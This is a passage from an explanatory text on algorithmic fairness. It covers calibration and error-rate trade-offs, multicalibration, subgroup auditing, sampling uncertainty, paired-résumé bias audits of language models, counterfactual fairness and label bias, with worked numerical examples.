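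Equalizing the average scores of unqualified people instead is impossible here, because group b's average would have to rise from 0.09 to 0.23, but it reaches only 0.20 when everyone in the group receives its base rate. In general, the method works only if the higher of the two groups' costs is no greater than the other group's cost would be if all its members received their base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues reached this limit when they tried to equalize false positives in COMPAS. With the calibrated labels described earlier, Black defendants who were not rearrested would have an average score of 0.48, but white defendants would average only 0.39 even if the court gave each of them their group's base rate. On US income data, the method equalized false negatives between men and women, but overall errors increased and the gap in false positives widened. On heart-disease data, the harm from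 errors was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older people, so little had to change.

If base rates differ, a calibrated system can equalize two different error measures across groups only when its predictions are perfect. Even for one measure, the method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, because it discards information about randomly chosen people. Another method could spread this loss of accuracy more evenly but could not reduce it. If the original scores are the best available, no other calibrated scores that equalize the measure have fewer errors. Pleiss and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be wiser to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that better data about the group with the higher error would help most.

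### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

Pleiss and colleagues equalize average scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration only for the scores and equal error rates only for the decisions made by applying the same cutoff to everyone. An earlier version of the running example met both requirements with a cutoff of 0.4.

They prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores and a cutoff c exactly when, in each group, the share of people with a positive outcome is at least c among those selected and below c among those rejected. These conditions are necessary because everyone selected scores at least c, everyone rejected scores less, and the average of calibrated scores equals the share of positives. They are sufficient because the designer can give everyone selected from a group a score equal to the share of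 positives among them, and do the same for everyone rejected. These scores are calibrated and fall on the correct sides of the cutoff.

In the running example, 80% of the people selected in group a and 50% of those selected in group b are qualified, as are 20% and about 6%, respectively, of the people rejected. Any cutoff above 0.2 and up to 0.5 therefore works. A higher cutoff requires more accurate software. With equal error rates and a base rate of 20% in group b, a cutoff of c requires the software to select qualified people at a rate at least 4c/(1 − c) times the rate for unqualified people. This minimum ratio is 4 for a cutoff of 0.5 and 36 for a cutoff of 0.9.

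When the conditions hold, Reich and Vijaykumar first find the equal error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss, then find the most accurate calibrated scores that produce those rates. They applied the method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54 and removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated.

They also simulated a lender, using US survey data with more than 1,800 features to predict who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The lender approved applicants who scored above about 0.9. Here they equalized only the true positive rates of more and less educated applicants.

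| Scores | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Calibrated, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Most accurate, sensitive features removed | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% |

Requiring equal true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and requiring calibration as well did not raise it further. Removing sensitive features, a common practice, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

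The method has other drawbacks. Predictive values still differ, so a "high risk" decision implies a different probability of the outcome in each group, even though a score of 0.6 implies the same probability in both. The designer needs to know each person's group and has to reassign some scores at random. The error rates match only at the intended cutoff, unless the designer accepts less accurate scores that work for a range of cutoffs. The decision-maker must also not see the original scores, because a lender that wants to maximize profit would prefer them. The new scores lead such a lender to fairer decisions only because they contain less information.

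### How much signal a given amount of unfairness allows

For decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much predictive signal an organization can keep if it tolerates some inequality in both selection rates and error rates. They define total unfairness as the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In either group, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is then limited by

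signal ≤ total unfairness ÷ base-rate gap.

The bound follows from their equation for the gap in selection rates. The running example meets it exactly, with 18 points of unfairness, a base-rate gap of 30 points and a signal of 0.6. The employer could reduce its unfairness by rejecting a random half of the applicants. The selection rates would fall to 25% and 16%, halving both the gap between them and the signal. But the ratio of the selection rates would still be 0.64, so the employer would do no better under the four-fifths rule.

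When error rates are equal, better predictions widen the gap in selection rates, as in the hiring example, but they reduce the conflict between calibration and balance. With a tool as weak as COMPAS, a tolerance of 5 points therefore barely helps reconcile calibration with balance, but it is enough to reconcile equal selection rates with equal error rates. If both groups had the white defendants' error rates, their selection rates would differ by only 3.5 points, as calculated earlier.

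To find the best rule for a particular dataset, Matsui Smola and Smola use a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints:

1. Estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome.
2. In each group, let the rule draw its threshold at random from the scores that occur there. The selection and error rates are then weighted averages of the rates at each threshold.
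3. Choose the weights that give the most signal without exceeding a chosen amount of unfairness.

The experiment used income data for men and women (the Adult dataset), COMPAS data for Black and white defendants, and California census data for white and non-white people. The base rates differed between groups by 20, 13 and 9 points, respectively. In all three datasets, the best rules stayed on the bound up to the most informative rule with equal error rates. More informative rules had unequal error rates and fell below the bound.

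In all 30 combinations of a dataset and a random split, the best rule with equal error rates gave the group that was harder to predict as much signal as any threshold could. Relaxing the requirement of equal error rates added signal only for the other group. Three existing methods that try to remove group information from the features before training mostly did much worse than the bound allows.

The best rules use different thresholds for different groups, which US law forbids for employment tests. The measure of unfairness also gives differences in selection rates and error rates equal weight, but an organization may have good reasons to weigh them differently.

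### The cost of the last few points

In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) considers separation alone and asks how much utility is lost with each further step towards it. Xu measures both with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if they are independent. Utility is the mutual information between the prediction and the outcome. The violation of separation is the mutual information between the prediction and the group among people with the same outcome.

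If an organization can choose at random between predictors and records which one it used, each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. Choosing between two predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to the best possible trade-off.

A loss of utility is not inevitable, however. Xu proves that there must be one if three conditions hold:

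- Among people with the same outcome, the features are independent of the group.
- Every outcome that occurs in one group also occurs in the other.
- Knowing the group improves predictions beyond what the features allow.

A predictor that satisfies separation exactly can then achieve no more utility than the best one that does not use group membership. The first condition may not hold in raw data, and there is still no general account of when the loss is unavoidable.

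In Xu's experiments, allowing a small fairness violation preserved much more utility on a bank's marketing data than on the Adult and COMPAS data. On the bank data, predictors kept almost all their utility with a very small violation but lost it quickly as the violation approached zero. On the other two datasets, utility declined only gradually as the violation shrank.

Xu also found that checking only the decisions can miss a violation. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, several methods produced decisions that nearly satisfied separation, although the underlying probabilities still depended on the group.

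### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that satisfying a finite list of criteria never certifies fairness. In the basic version of the theorem, each criterion requires some function of the features X to have the same average in both groups. The selection rate is one such average. If the features have different distributions in the two groups, a system that satisfies any finite number of these criteria still violates another.

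Suppose the only feature is a test graded 0, 1 or 2. A third of group a gets each grade, while in group b a quarter gets 0, half gets 1 and a quarter gets 2. The average grade is 1 in both groups, which satisfies the criterion of equal averages, but the share with a grade of 1 differs. With three grades, two groups that match on both the average and this share have the same distribution, so checking these two criteria is enough.

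With infinitely many possible values, no finite list of criteria can guarantee that two groups have the same distribution. Given m criteria and two groups with identical distributions, we can divide the values into m + 2 regions and shift probability between them in one group. The criteria and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 give m + 1 linear equations for the m + 2 unknown shifts. These equations have a nonzero solution, so the groups can differ and still meet all m criteria.

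This theorem uses "unfair" unusually broadly, to cover any difference between the groups' data. An employer that hires by lottery has equal selection rates and equal error rates, but if applicants in one group are older on average, the lottery still violates a criterion that compares ages. Matsui Smola and Smola therefore attribute unfairness to the data rather than the algorithm, and acknowledge that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. So the theorem gives no reason to suspect that a particular system that passes an audit treats anyone badly.

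A short list of criteria can still capture most of the difference between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola selected criteria that account for as much variation in the data as possible, and measured the squared distance between the groups' distributions. Only 10% of this squared distance remained after 2 criteria on the COMPAS data, 12 on Adult and 30 on the California data.

For audits, the theorem matters most when a system produces scores. If a score can take infinitely many values, an auditor cannot establish independence or separation by comparing selection rates or error rates at a finite number of cutoffs. A yes-or-no decision is simpler to audit because separation then requires only equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

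## Measuring the gaps with many groups and limited data

An auditor who has chosen a fairness criterion must still decide how to measure violations numerically, then estimate their size from a limited sample of people. Both steps get harder as the number of groups grows.

### Turning a criterion into a number

A gap between two groups' rates can look small as a difference but large as a ratio, especially when the rates are low. For example, selection rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

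With more than two groups, a common measure is the highest rate minus the lowest. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) uses this gap for demographic parity. For conditional parity, it calculates the gap at each level of W and averages over the levels.

We can also measure dependence directly with mutual information, which works for any number of groups and outcomes, as Xu did for separation. In the running example, the mutual information between group and decision is 0.024 bits. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual share of each combination of group and decision and the share expected under independence. In the example, it is 0.09. Vologdin and colleagues use it instead of mutual information in databases that add random noise to protect privacy, because a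 single record can change mutual information too much.

Both dependence measures give little weight to small groups. If group b made up 5% of the applicants instead of half and the selection rates stayed the same, mutual information would fall to 0.005 bits and total variation distance to 0.017, but the largest gap would still be 18 points.

Separation involves two gaps, one in false positive rates and one in false negative rates, and adding them when they have opposite signs can hide a violation. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) prints a formula that adds the two gaps, takes the absolute value of the sum and halves it. For COMPAS, the gaps between Black and white defendants are +21 and −20 points, so the formula gives less than one point. Taking absolute values before adding gives about 21, and the paper's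 verbal description suggests that this was the intended formula. The cancellation matters because any system that is more lenient towards one group tends to produce gaps with opposite signs.

### How uncertain a measured gap is

Suppose an auditor of the hiring software sees only 100 applicants from each group and happens to find the true selection rates, 50% and 32%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

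√(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.32 × 0.68/100) = 0.068.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 5 to 31 points. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 0.91. The auditor can conclude that the rates differ, but can't rule out that the software passes the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants per group, the intervals narrow to 14–22 points for the gap and 0.57–0.71 for the ratio.

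True positive rates are less certain because only qualified people count towards them. Among 100 applicants from each group, about 50 are qualified in group a and 20 in group b. The software's true positive rate is 80% in both, but the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.106,

so a sample could easily show a gap of 20 points where none exists. To estimate the gap to within 5 points, the auditor needs about 490 qualified people per group, which means about 2,460 applicants from group b. If only 2% of a group were qualified, a sample of 100 would contain about two qualified people, and with exactly two the measured rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

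Another problem with the largest gap across many groups is that sampling error inflates it on average. Suppose an employer selects exactly half of every group, so every true gap is zero. If we sample 100 people from each group, the measured gap between two groups averages about 6 percentage points. With ten groups, the largest gap averages about 15 points.

### Gaps hidden in combinations of groups

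Checking race and sex separately can miss gaps in their combinations. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a system selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, the selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and white women and 0% for Black women and white men.

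| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex separately, but it rejects every Black woman. If half the people in each combination of race and sex are qualified, it also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute separately.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading language models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for making systems fair met their targets on single attributes but left substantial gaps in subgroups defined by several attributes.

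Kearns and colleagues therefore require approximate parity across a large collection of subgroups, such as every combination of the protected attributes. The collection needs a limit because it could otherwise include the subgroup of people the system misclassifies. Any system that makes mistakes treats that subgroup very badly, but an auditor can identify it only after the mistakes are made.

The number of subgroups doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes define 1,024 subgroups, so an auditor who wants 100 people in each needs at least 102,400 people, or far more if some subgroups are rare. Testing 1,000 subgroups that have no real gap would also produce about 50 false alarms at the usual 5% significance level. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% makes each confidence interval about twice as wide, and restoring the original width takes about four times as many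 people per subgroup.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so the amount of data needed grows roughly with the number of attributes instead of the number of combinations. But this weighting removes most of the protection for small groups. If a system selects half of all applicants and nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the weighted gap is only 0.5 × 0.01, or half a percentage point.

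Finding the worst-treated subgroup is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to finding the simple rule that best fits noisy data, and no known method does that efficiently in every case. Ordinary machine learning methods often find a good enough rule, so an auditor can train a model to predict, from the protected attributes alone, whom the system selects. If the learned rule predicts selection well, it describes a subgroup with an unusual selection rate.

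In a training method based on the same idea, one program proposes a classifier, another searches for the subgroup it treats worst, and the first adjusts the classifier. On a dataset about crime in US communities with 18 protected attributes, the method roughly equalized false positive rates across all subgroups defined by applying a cutoff to a weighted sum of the attributes. The resulting classifiers still had some predictive power.

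### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extend calibration to many subgroups in a similar way. They build up the requirement in three stages:

1. Accuracy on average: a group's average score is close to the share of its members with a positive outcome.
2. Calibration: the same holds among the group's members at each score.
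3. Multicalibration: calibration holds, to within a tolerance α, for every set of people in a large collection.

The sets can overlap and need not involve protected attributes. A collection might contain every set that a combination of four features can define.

The bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood alone gave everyone in the north 0.8 and everyone in the south 0.6. This score fails multicalibration if the collection of groups includes strong applicants, because those in the south scored 0.6 although 90% of them repay.

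An algorithm can repair such a score. It looks for a set and a score where the actual repayment rate of the members with that score differs from it by more than α, changes their scores to that rate, and repeats until no such gap remains. If the collection contains the set of all applicants, each group and the set of strong applicants, four corrections are enough for the bank's 2,000 applicants.

| Correction | People | Old score | New score | Average squared error afterwards |
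|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.200 |
| Strong applicants who score 0.6 | 400 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.182 |
| Strong applicants who score 0.8 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.178 |
| Everyone who still scores 0.6 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.166 |
| Everyone who still scores 0.8 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.150 |

The bank ends up with the score based on income and credit history. Moving the scores of a share q of the applicants by δ to their true average lowers the average squared error by qδ². These corrections never reduce accuracy, and they must eventually end because the error cannot fall below zero. Multicalibration does not equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose to strengthen calibration instead because equal error rates can conflict with accurate prediction.

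A real bank has to estimate the repayment rates from a sample. Each correction depends on earlier ones, so reusing the same data risks fitting noise, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrow techniques from privacy research to prevent this. Their first upper bound on the sample size is proportional to

log(number of sets) ÷ (α⁶γ⁶),

where γ is the population share of the smallest set. Going from a thousand sets to a million only doubles this bound, but halving the smallest set multiplies it by 64. They go on to improve the bound, and a bank may need much less data in practice. Small sets remain the expensive part, and protecting every possible set would require essentially perfect predictions.

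### Outcomes with more than two classes

Many systems sort people into several classes, such as loan tiers or levels of medical urgency. Analysts often simplify this by comparing one class with all the others combined. Grazioso and colleagues tested how much this distorts five metrics: demographic parity, conditional demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy. They define each metric as the largest gap between any two groups across all classes. For equalized odds, they take the largest gap across every pairing of true and predicted class.

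They trained random forests on two datasets. One was the Adult income data, which they divided into three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The table gives the gaps between men and women in percentage points.

| Metric | All three classes | Low income, less education vs. rest | Low income, more education vs. rest | High income vs. rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
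| Demographic parity | 32.3 | 4.9 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 33.3 | 7.8 | 33.3 | 28.5 |
| Equalized odds | 33.4 | 9.1 | 33.4 | 17.8 |
| Predictive parity | 6.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Equal accuracy | 3.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 12.5 |

An analyst who looked only at the first class would find a 5-point gap in demographic parity and miss a 32-point gap. Merging classes can also exaggerate a gap. In the last column, confusing the two low-income classes no longer counts as a mistake, which changes the accuracy for men and women by different amounts.

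Comparing each class with the rest and taking the largest gap solves the problem for demographic parity, because on any single dataset that gap equals the full measure. This isn't enough for equalized odds, because merging classes hides which mistakes the system makes. In the second dataset, which records whether students graduated, dropped out or remained enrolled, the largest of the three simplified gaps between men and women was 11.7 points, compared with 14.9 for the full measure.

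Equal accuracy can mislead even when all the classes are included. Grazioso and colleagues imagine two men and two women, where one man and one woman can repay a loan. A bank that lends to both men and neither woman is 50% accurate for each sex.

Their most striking results are also the least reliable. When they combined sex with international status in the student data, the gap in equalized odds was 61 points, and it rose to 90 when they added artificial examples of rare groups to the training data. International men made up only 0.68% of the students, about 30 of 4,424. They split the data into ten parts and averaged the metrics over them, so each part contained about three international men, each of whom could have one of three outcomes. A rate based on one person is either 0% or 100%, so the largest gap between groups will tend to involve such rates.

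### When the protected attribute is missing

Many employers and lenders do not record race, so auditors guess it from names and addresses, as Coots and colleagues' lending platform did. Suppose an auditor guesses the group of the 2,000 applicants in the running example and is right 90% of the time in each group. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured selection rates are

guessed group a: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 32% = 48.2%

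guessed group b: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 32% = 33.8%.

The gap shrinks from 18 points to 14.4. An auditor who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

But the auditor's mistakes may be related to the software's decisions, because both can depend on names. Suppose 200 people in group b have names typical of group a, and the software selects 60% of them but only 25% of the other 800. An auditor who counts those 200 as members of group a finds selection rates of 52% for group a and 25% for group b, a gap of 27 points instead of 18.

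If the auditor assumes nothing about the mistakes, the data are consistent with a wide range of gaps. In the 90% example, each guessed group contains 100 misplaced people, and the employer might have selected all of them or none. The true gap could be anywhere from 34 points in favour of group a to 6 points in favour of group b. Asking a sample of applicants which group they belong to would narrow the range, because the auditor could then check how the mistakes relate to the decisions.

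Guesses can also be much more accurate for some groups than for others. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave four language models 504 résumés with names, affiliations and other clues to the applicant's background. The models identified the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but in 48% for Native American applicants and 8% for white applicants, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. A single correction for the average error rate would therefore be wrong for most groups.

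### Auditing language models that screen applicants

An auditor can avoid guessing by inventing the applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant should get a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. A similar test of 13 models compared men and women in 48,048 pairs.

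The table shows six of the models. Positive gaps favour white applicants or men, and all gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Released | Callback rate in the race test | White minus Black (95% interval) | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
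| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

Only the oldest model favoured white applicants and men. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. In the gender test, ten of the 12 newer models favoured women.

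The intervals are narrow partly because the applicants are paired. Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, and the difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. Gemma-4-31B's answers differed in only 547 pairs, and its gap was −0.67 points with a margin of error of 0.20. With unrelated applicants instead of pairs, the margin would have been about 0.9 points, too wide to detect the gap.

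Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among US employers. That comparison depends on measuring gaps as differences rather than ratios. In an earlier field experiment they cite, a gap of 3.2 points meant that white applicants got 50% more callbacks, because employers rarely called anyone back. GPT-3.5-turbo called back nearly everyone, so its gap of 2.1 points gave white applicants only about 2% more callbacks. Among the models in both tests, only Claude 3 Haiku's gap between men and women falls below the four-fifths threshold, with the rate for men about 0.79 times the rate for women.

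The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model has to produce. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in callbacks, but when Keita and colleagues had it estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, it gave the male versions $899 more on average. Part of that gap came from wording. For example, the résumés described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". Even with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models they tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter.

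### Why these audits compare only selection rates

Invented applicants never do the job, so there is no outcome Y to record. Without it, an auditor cannot calculate true positive rates, false positive rates or predictive values, and so cannot test separation or sufficiency. The auditor can only compare selection rates. Pairing makes these more informative than usual, because a systematic difference between applicants who are identical except for their names shows that the name affected the decision. But the comparison does not show how a model would treat real applicants, whose experience and education may differ between groups, or whether the model chooses good candidates.

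Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, partly solve this by constructing résumés so that the right choice is known in advance. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that meets every stated requirement. They then created a weaker version that lacks some required qualifications and a stronger one that adds some preferred ones. A sound screener should choose the stronger of two candidates and decline to choose when they are equally qualified.

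An auditor can then compare errors between groups by counting how often a model fails to choose a better-qualified Black candidate over a white one, and how often it makes the reverse mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs on average, but many models fell below 95% in many cases. Models also often picked one of two equally qualified candidates, and for some jobs, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women. The built-in answer is based only on which résumé lists more of what the employer asked for, which is a narrower measure than how well someone does the job.

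## Causes and recording errors that the criteria cannot detect

More data would make an auditor's estimates of the gaps more precise, but it would not explain why the gaps exist or show whether the recorded outcomes are accurate.

### Two scenarios with identical statistics

The fairness criteria are observational, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of group A, features X, outcome Y and score R, or how often each combination of their values occurs. Two situations with the same joint distribution satisfy the same criteria, even if different causes produced them.

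Hardt and colleagues construct two such situations. Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, show how they differ. For example, A → X → Y means that the group affects the outcome only through a feature. Their example involves a lender and two groups of equal size, coded A = 1 and A = −1. Borrowers who repay have Y = 1 and those who default have Y = −1.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
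|---|---|---|
| Diagram | X₁ ← A → Y → X₂ | A → X₃ → Y |
| Features | X₁: language spoken at home, which reveals the group; X₂: financial activity, which reflects whether the person will repay | X₃: wealth |
| Most accurate score | X₂ + A | X₃ |
| Best score that satisfies separation | X₂ | X₃ − A |

In Scenario I, the most accurate score adds or subtracts a point for group membership, which looks like profiling. Two applicants from different groups with the same financial activity, X₂ = 0.5, get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment chances of 95% and 27%. In Scenario II, the most accurate score is wealth alone, and an applicant with a wealth of 1.5 has a 95% chance of repaying whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues see nothing directly discriminatory in using this score.

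The numbers are chosen so that the two scenarios match exactly:

1. In Scenario I, a share 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) of the group with A = a repays, which is 88% of one group and 12% of the other. X₂ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people who repay and on −1 for people who default.
2. The most accurate score, X₂ + A, therefore follows a mixture of two bell curves in each group, centred on a + 1 and a − 1. In Scenario II, wealth has exactly this distribution.
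3. In Scenario I, a person with a score of r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) in either group. In Scenario II, a person with a wealth of r repays with the same probability.

The joint distribution of group, outcome and score is therefore the same in both scenarios, and the most accurate score satisfies sufficiency but violates separation. Subtracting A from this score restores separation, which removes the profiling in Scenario I. In Scenario II, it gives the same score to a person with a wealth of 1.5 in one group and a person with a wealth of −0.5 in the other, although their chances of repaying are 95% and 27%.

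Even a table with all three features would not settle which scenario is real, because it would show only that X₃ = X₁ + X₂. To find out, one must know what the features mean or run an experiment. Giving people money should raise repayment rates if wealth causes repayment, while changing financial activity should have no effect on repayment if it only reflects it.

Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the effects cancel out and selection rates are equal. Ferrara's test examines the model itself. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to guess the group from these contributions. The test can expose biases that cancel out, but it would also flag the wealth score in Scenario II, because the contribution of wealth also reveals the group.

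### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a definition that uses causes directly. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with features x in group a, and for every possible decision y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

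U stands for background factors that nothing else in the causal model affects. Ŷ_{A←b}(U) is the decision the model implies for someone with those factors if we set their group to b, and both sides describe the same person.

In their example, a car insurer cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let A = 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggressiveness, and suppose that the preference for red cars is X = A + U. Checking a premium takes three steps:

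1. Infer the background factors from the data. A driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 has U = 0.5.
2. Change A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on A. X falls to 0.5.

If this driver's A were 0 instead of 1, a premium based on X would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, so that premium is counterfactually unfair to the driver even though the insurer never uses A. A premium based on X − A would stay at 0.5. Counterfactual fairness can therefore require an insurer to use the protected attribute.

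Conditional independence gives the opposite result. A premium based on X alone satisfies Ŷ ⊥ A | X because it is a fixed function of X. A premium based on X − A violates it, because among drivers with X = 1.5 it charges 0.5 to those in the group and 1.5 to everyone else. The criteria disagree because conditional independence compares different people with the same X, while counterfactual fairness compares one person under two values of A and lets X change.

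Any decision based only on factors that group membership does not affect is counterfactually fair. Few recorded features qualify, so developers usually have to infer hidden ones. Kusner and colleagues tried this using data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test. They assumed that race and sex affected all three. One version of their model inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable and had a prediction error of 0.929. Another used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict, and its error was 0.918. A model that used all the recorded features had an error of 0.873.

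The loss of accuracy is small, but both versions assume that the hidden quantity has the same distribution in every group. This resembles the "we're all equal" assumption behind equal selection rates, and no one can confirm it from the grades.

If the group affects the outcome, even a perfect predictor violates counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues defend this result with an example in which a prejudiced employer refuses to hire someone, and that person then defaults on a loan. A lender that predicts the default correctly still passes on the effect of the prejudice. But the definition also rejects all four scores in the lending scenarios, because each depends on something the group affects. To accept the wealth score and reject the profiling one, we would have to decide that the group may influence the score through wealth but not through language. Some versions of the definition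 allow this, but choosing which paths to permit raises the same problem as choosing which factor to permit in conditional parity.

### Untestable assumptions and the meaning of changing race

Counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that data can rarely confirm. Suppose half of each group holds a certificate, and an employer selects everyone who has one. In one model, group has no effect on who gets a certificate. In another, each person would get a certificate in one group but not in the other. Both models predict a 50% selection rate in each group, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random. Yet changing a person's group would change no one's outcome in the first model and everyone's in the second. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable.

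They argue that stating these assumptions openly is better than settling for criteria about averages, which allow a system to favour half of a group and harm the other half. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing on experiments and expert knowledge, and checking how much the conclusions change when the assumptions are relaxed. The method is therefore more useful for exploring possible explanations than for certifying that a system is fair.

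Critics also doubt that the question has a clear meaning. If a Black applicant had been born white, they might have grown up in a different neighbourhood, gone to a different school and applied for a different job. Holding all this fixed ignores much of how race affects people's lives. If we let it all change, it is unclear in what sense we are still discussing the same applicant.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For instance, an experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by changing the name on a résumé. This is a good answer for audits with paired résumés, where the change is well defined, but it is less convincing for the effects of race over a whole life. Kusner and Loftus also warn that experiments can underestimate discrimination because few aspects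 of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Separation and sufficiency use the outcome Y, so errors in recording Y can mislead an auditor even when the cause of a gap does not matter. Label bias is a systematic error of this kind, and it often affects one group more than another. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that wants to predict how good its employees will be but instead predicts their performance reviews, in which managers may underrate one group.

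In the running example, suppose that the records for group a are correct, but that they list only 200 of the 300 qualified people in group b as qualified. The software selects 80% of those 200, as before, but only 20% of the other 100. This could easily happen if the software learned from the same records to treat people like those 100 as unqualified.

| Measure | Group a | Group b, recorded | Group b, true |
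|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 56% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 94% | 82% |

The software selects 160 of the 200 qualified people in group b who are recorded as qualified and 20 of the 100 whom the records miss, so its true positive rate in that group is 180/300, or 60%. According to the records, the software satisfies separation, but a qualified person in group b is 20 percentage points less likely to get the job than one in group a. The same error makes the gaps in predictive values look larger than they are. The selection rates do not depend on the records, and the false positive rate in group b stays at 20% only because the software selects the missed people at the same rate as unqualified people.

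*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets and then trained models on them. The gap in true positive rates grew with the amount of bias in every experiment, mainly because the rate for the disadvantaged group changed. Label bias had a much larger effect than having too few members of that group in the training data.

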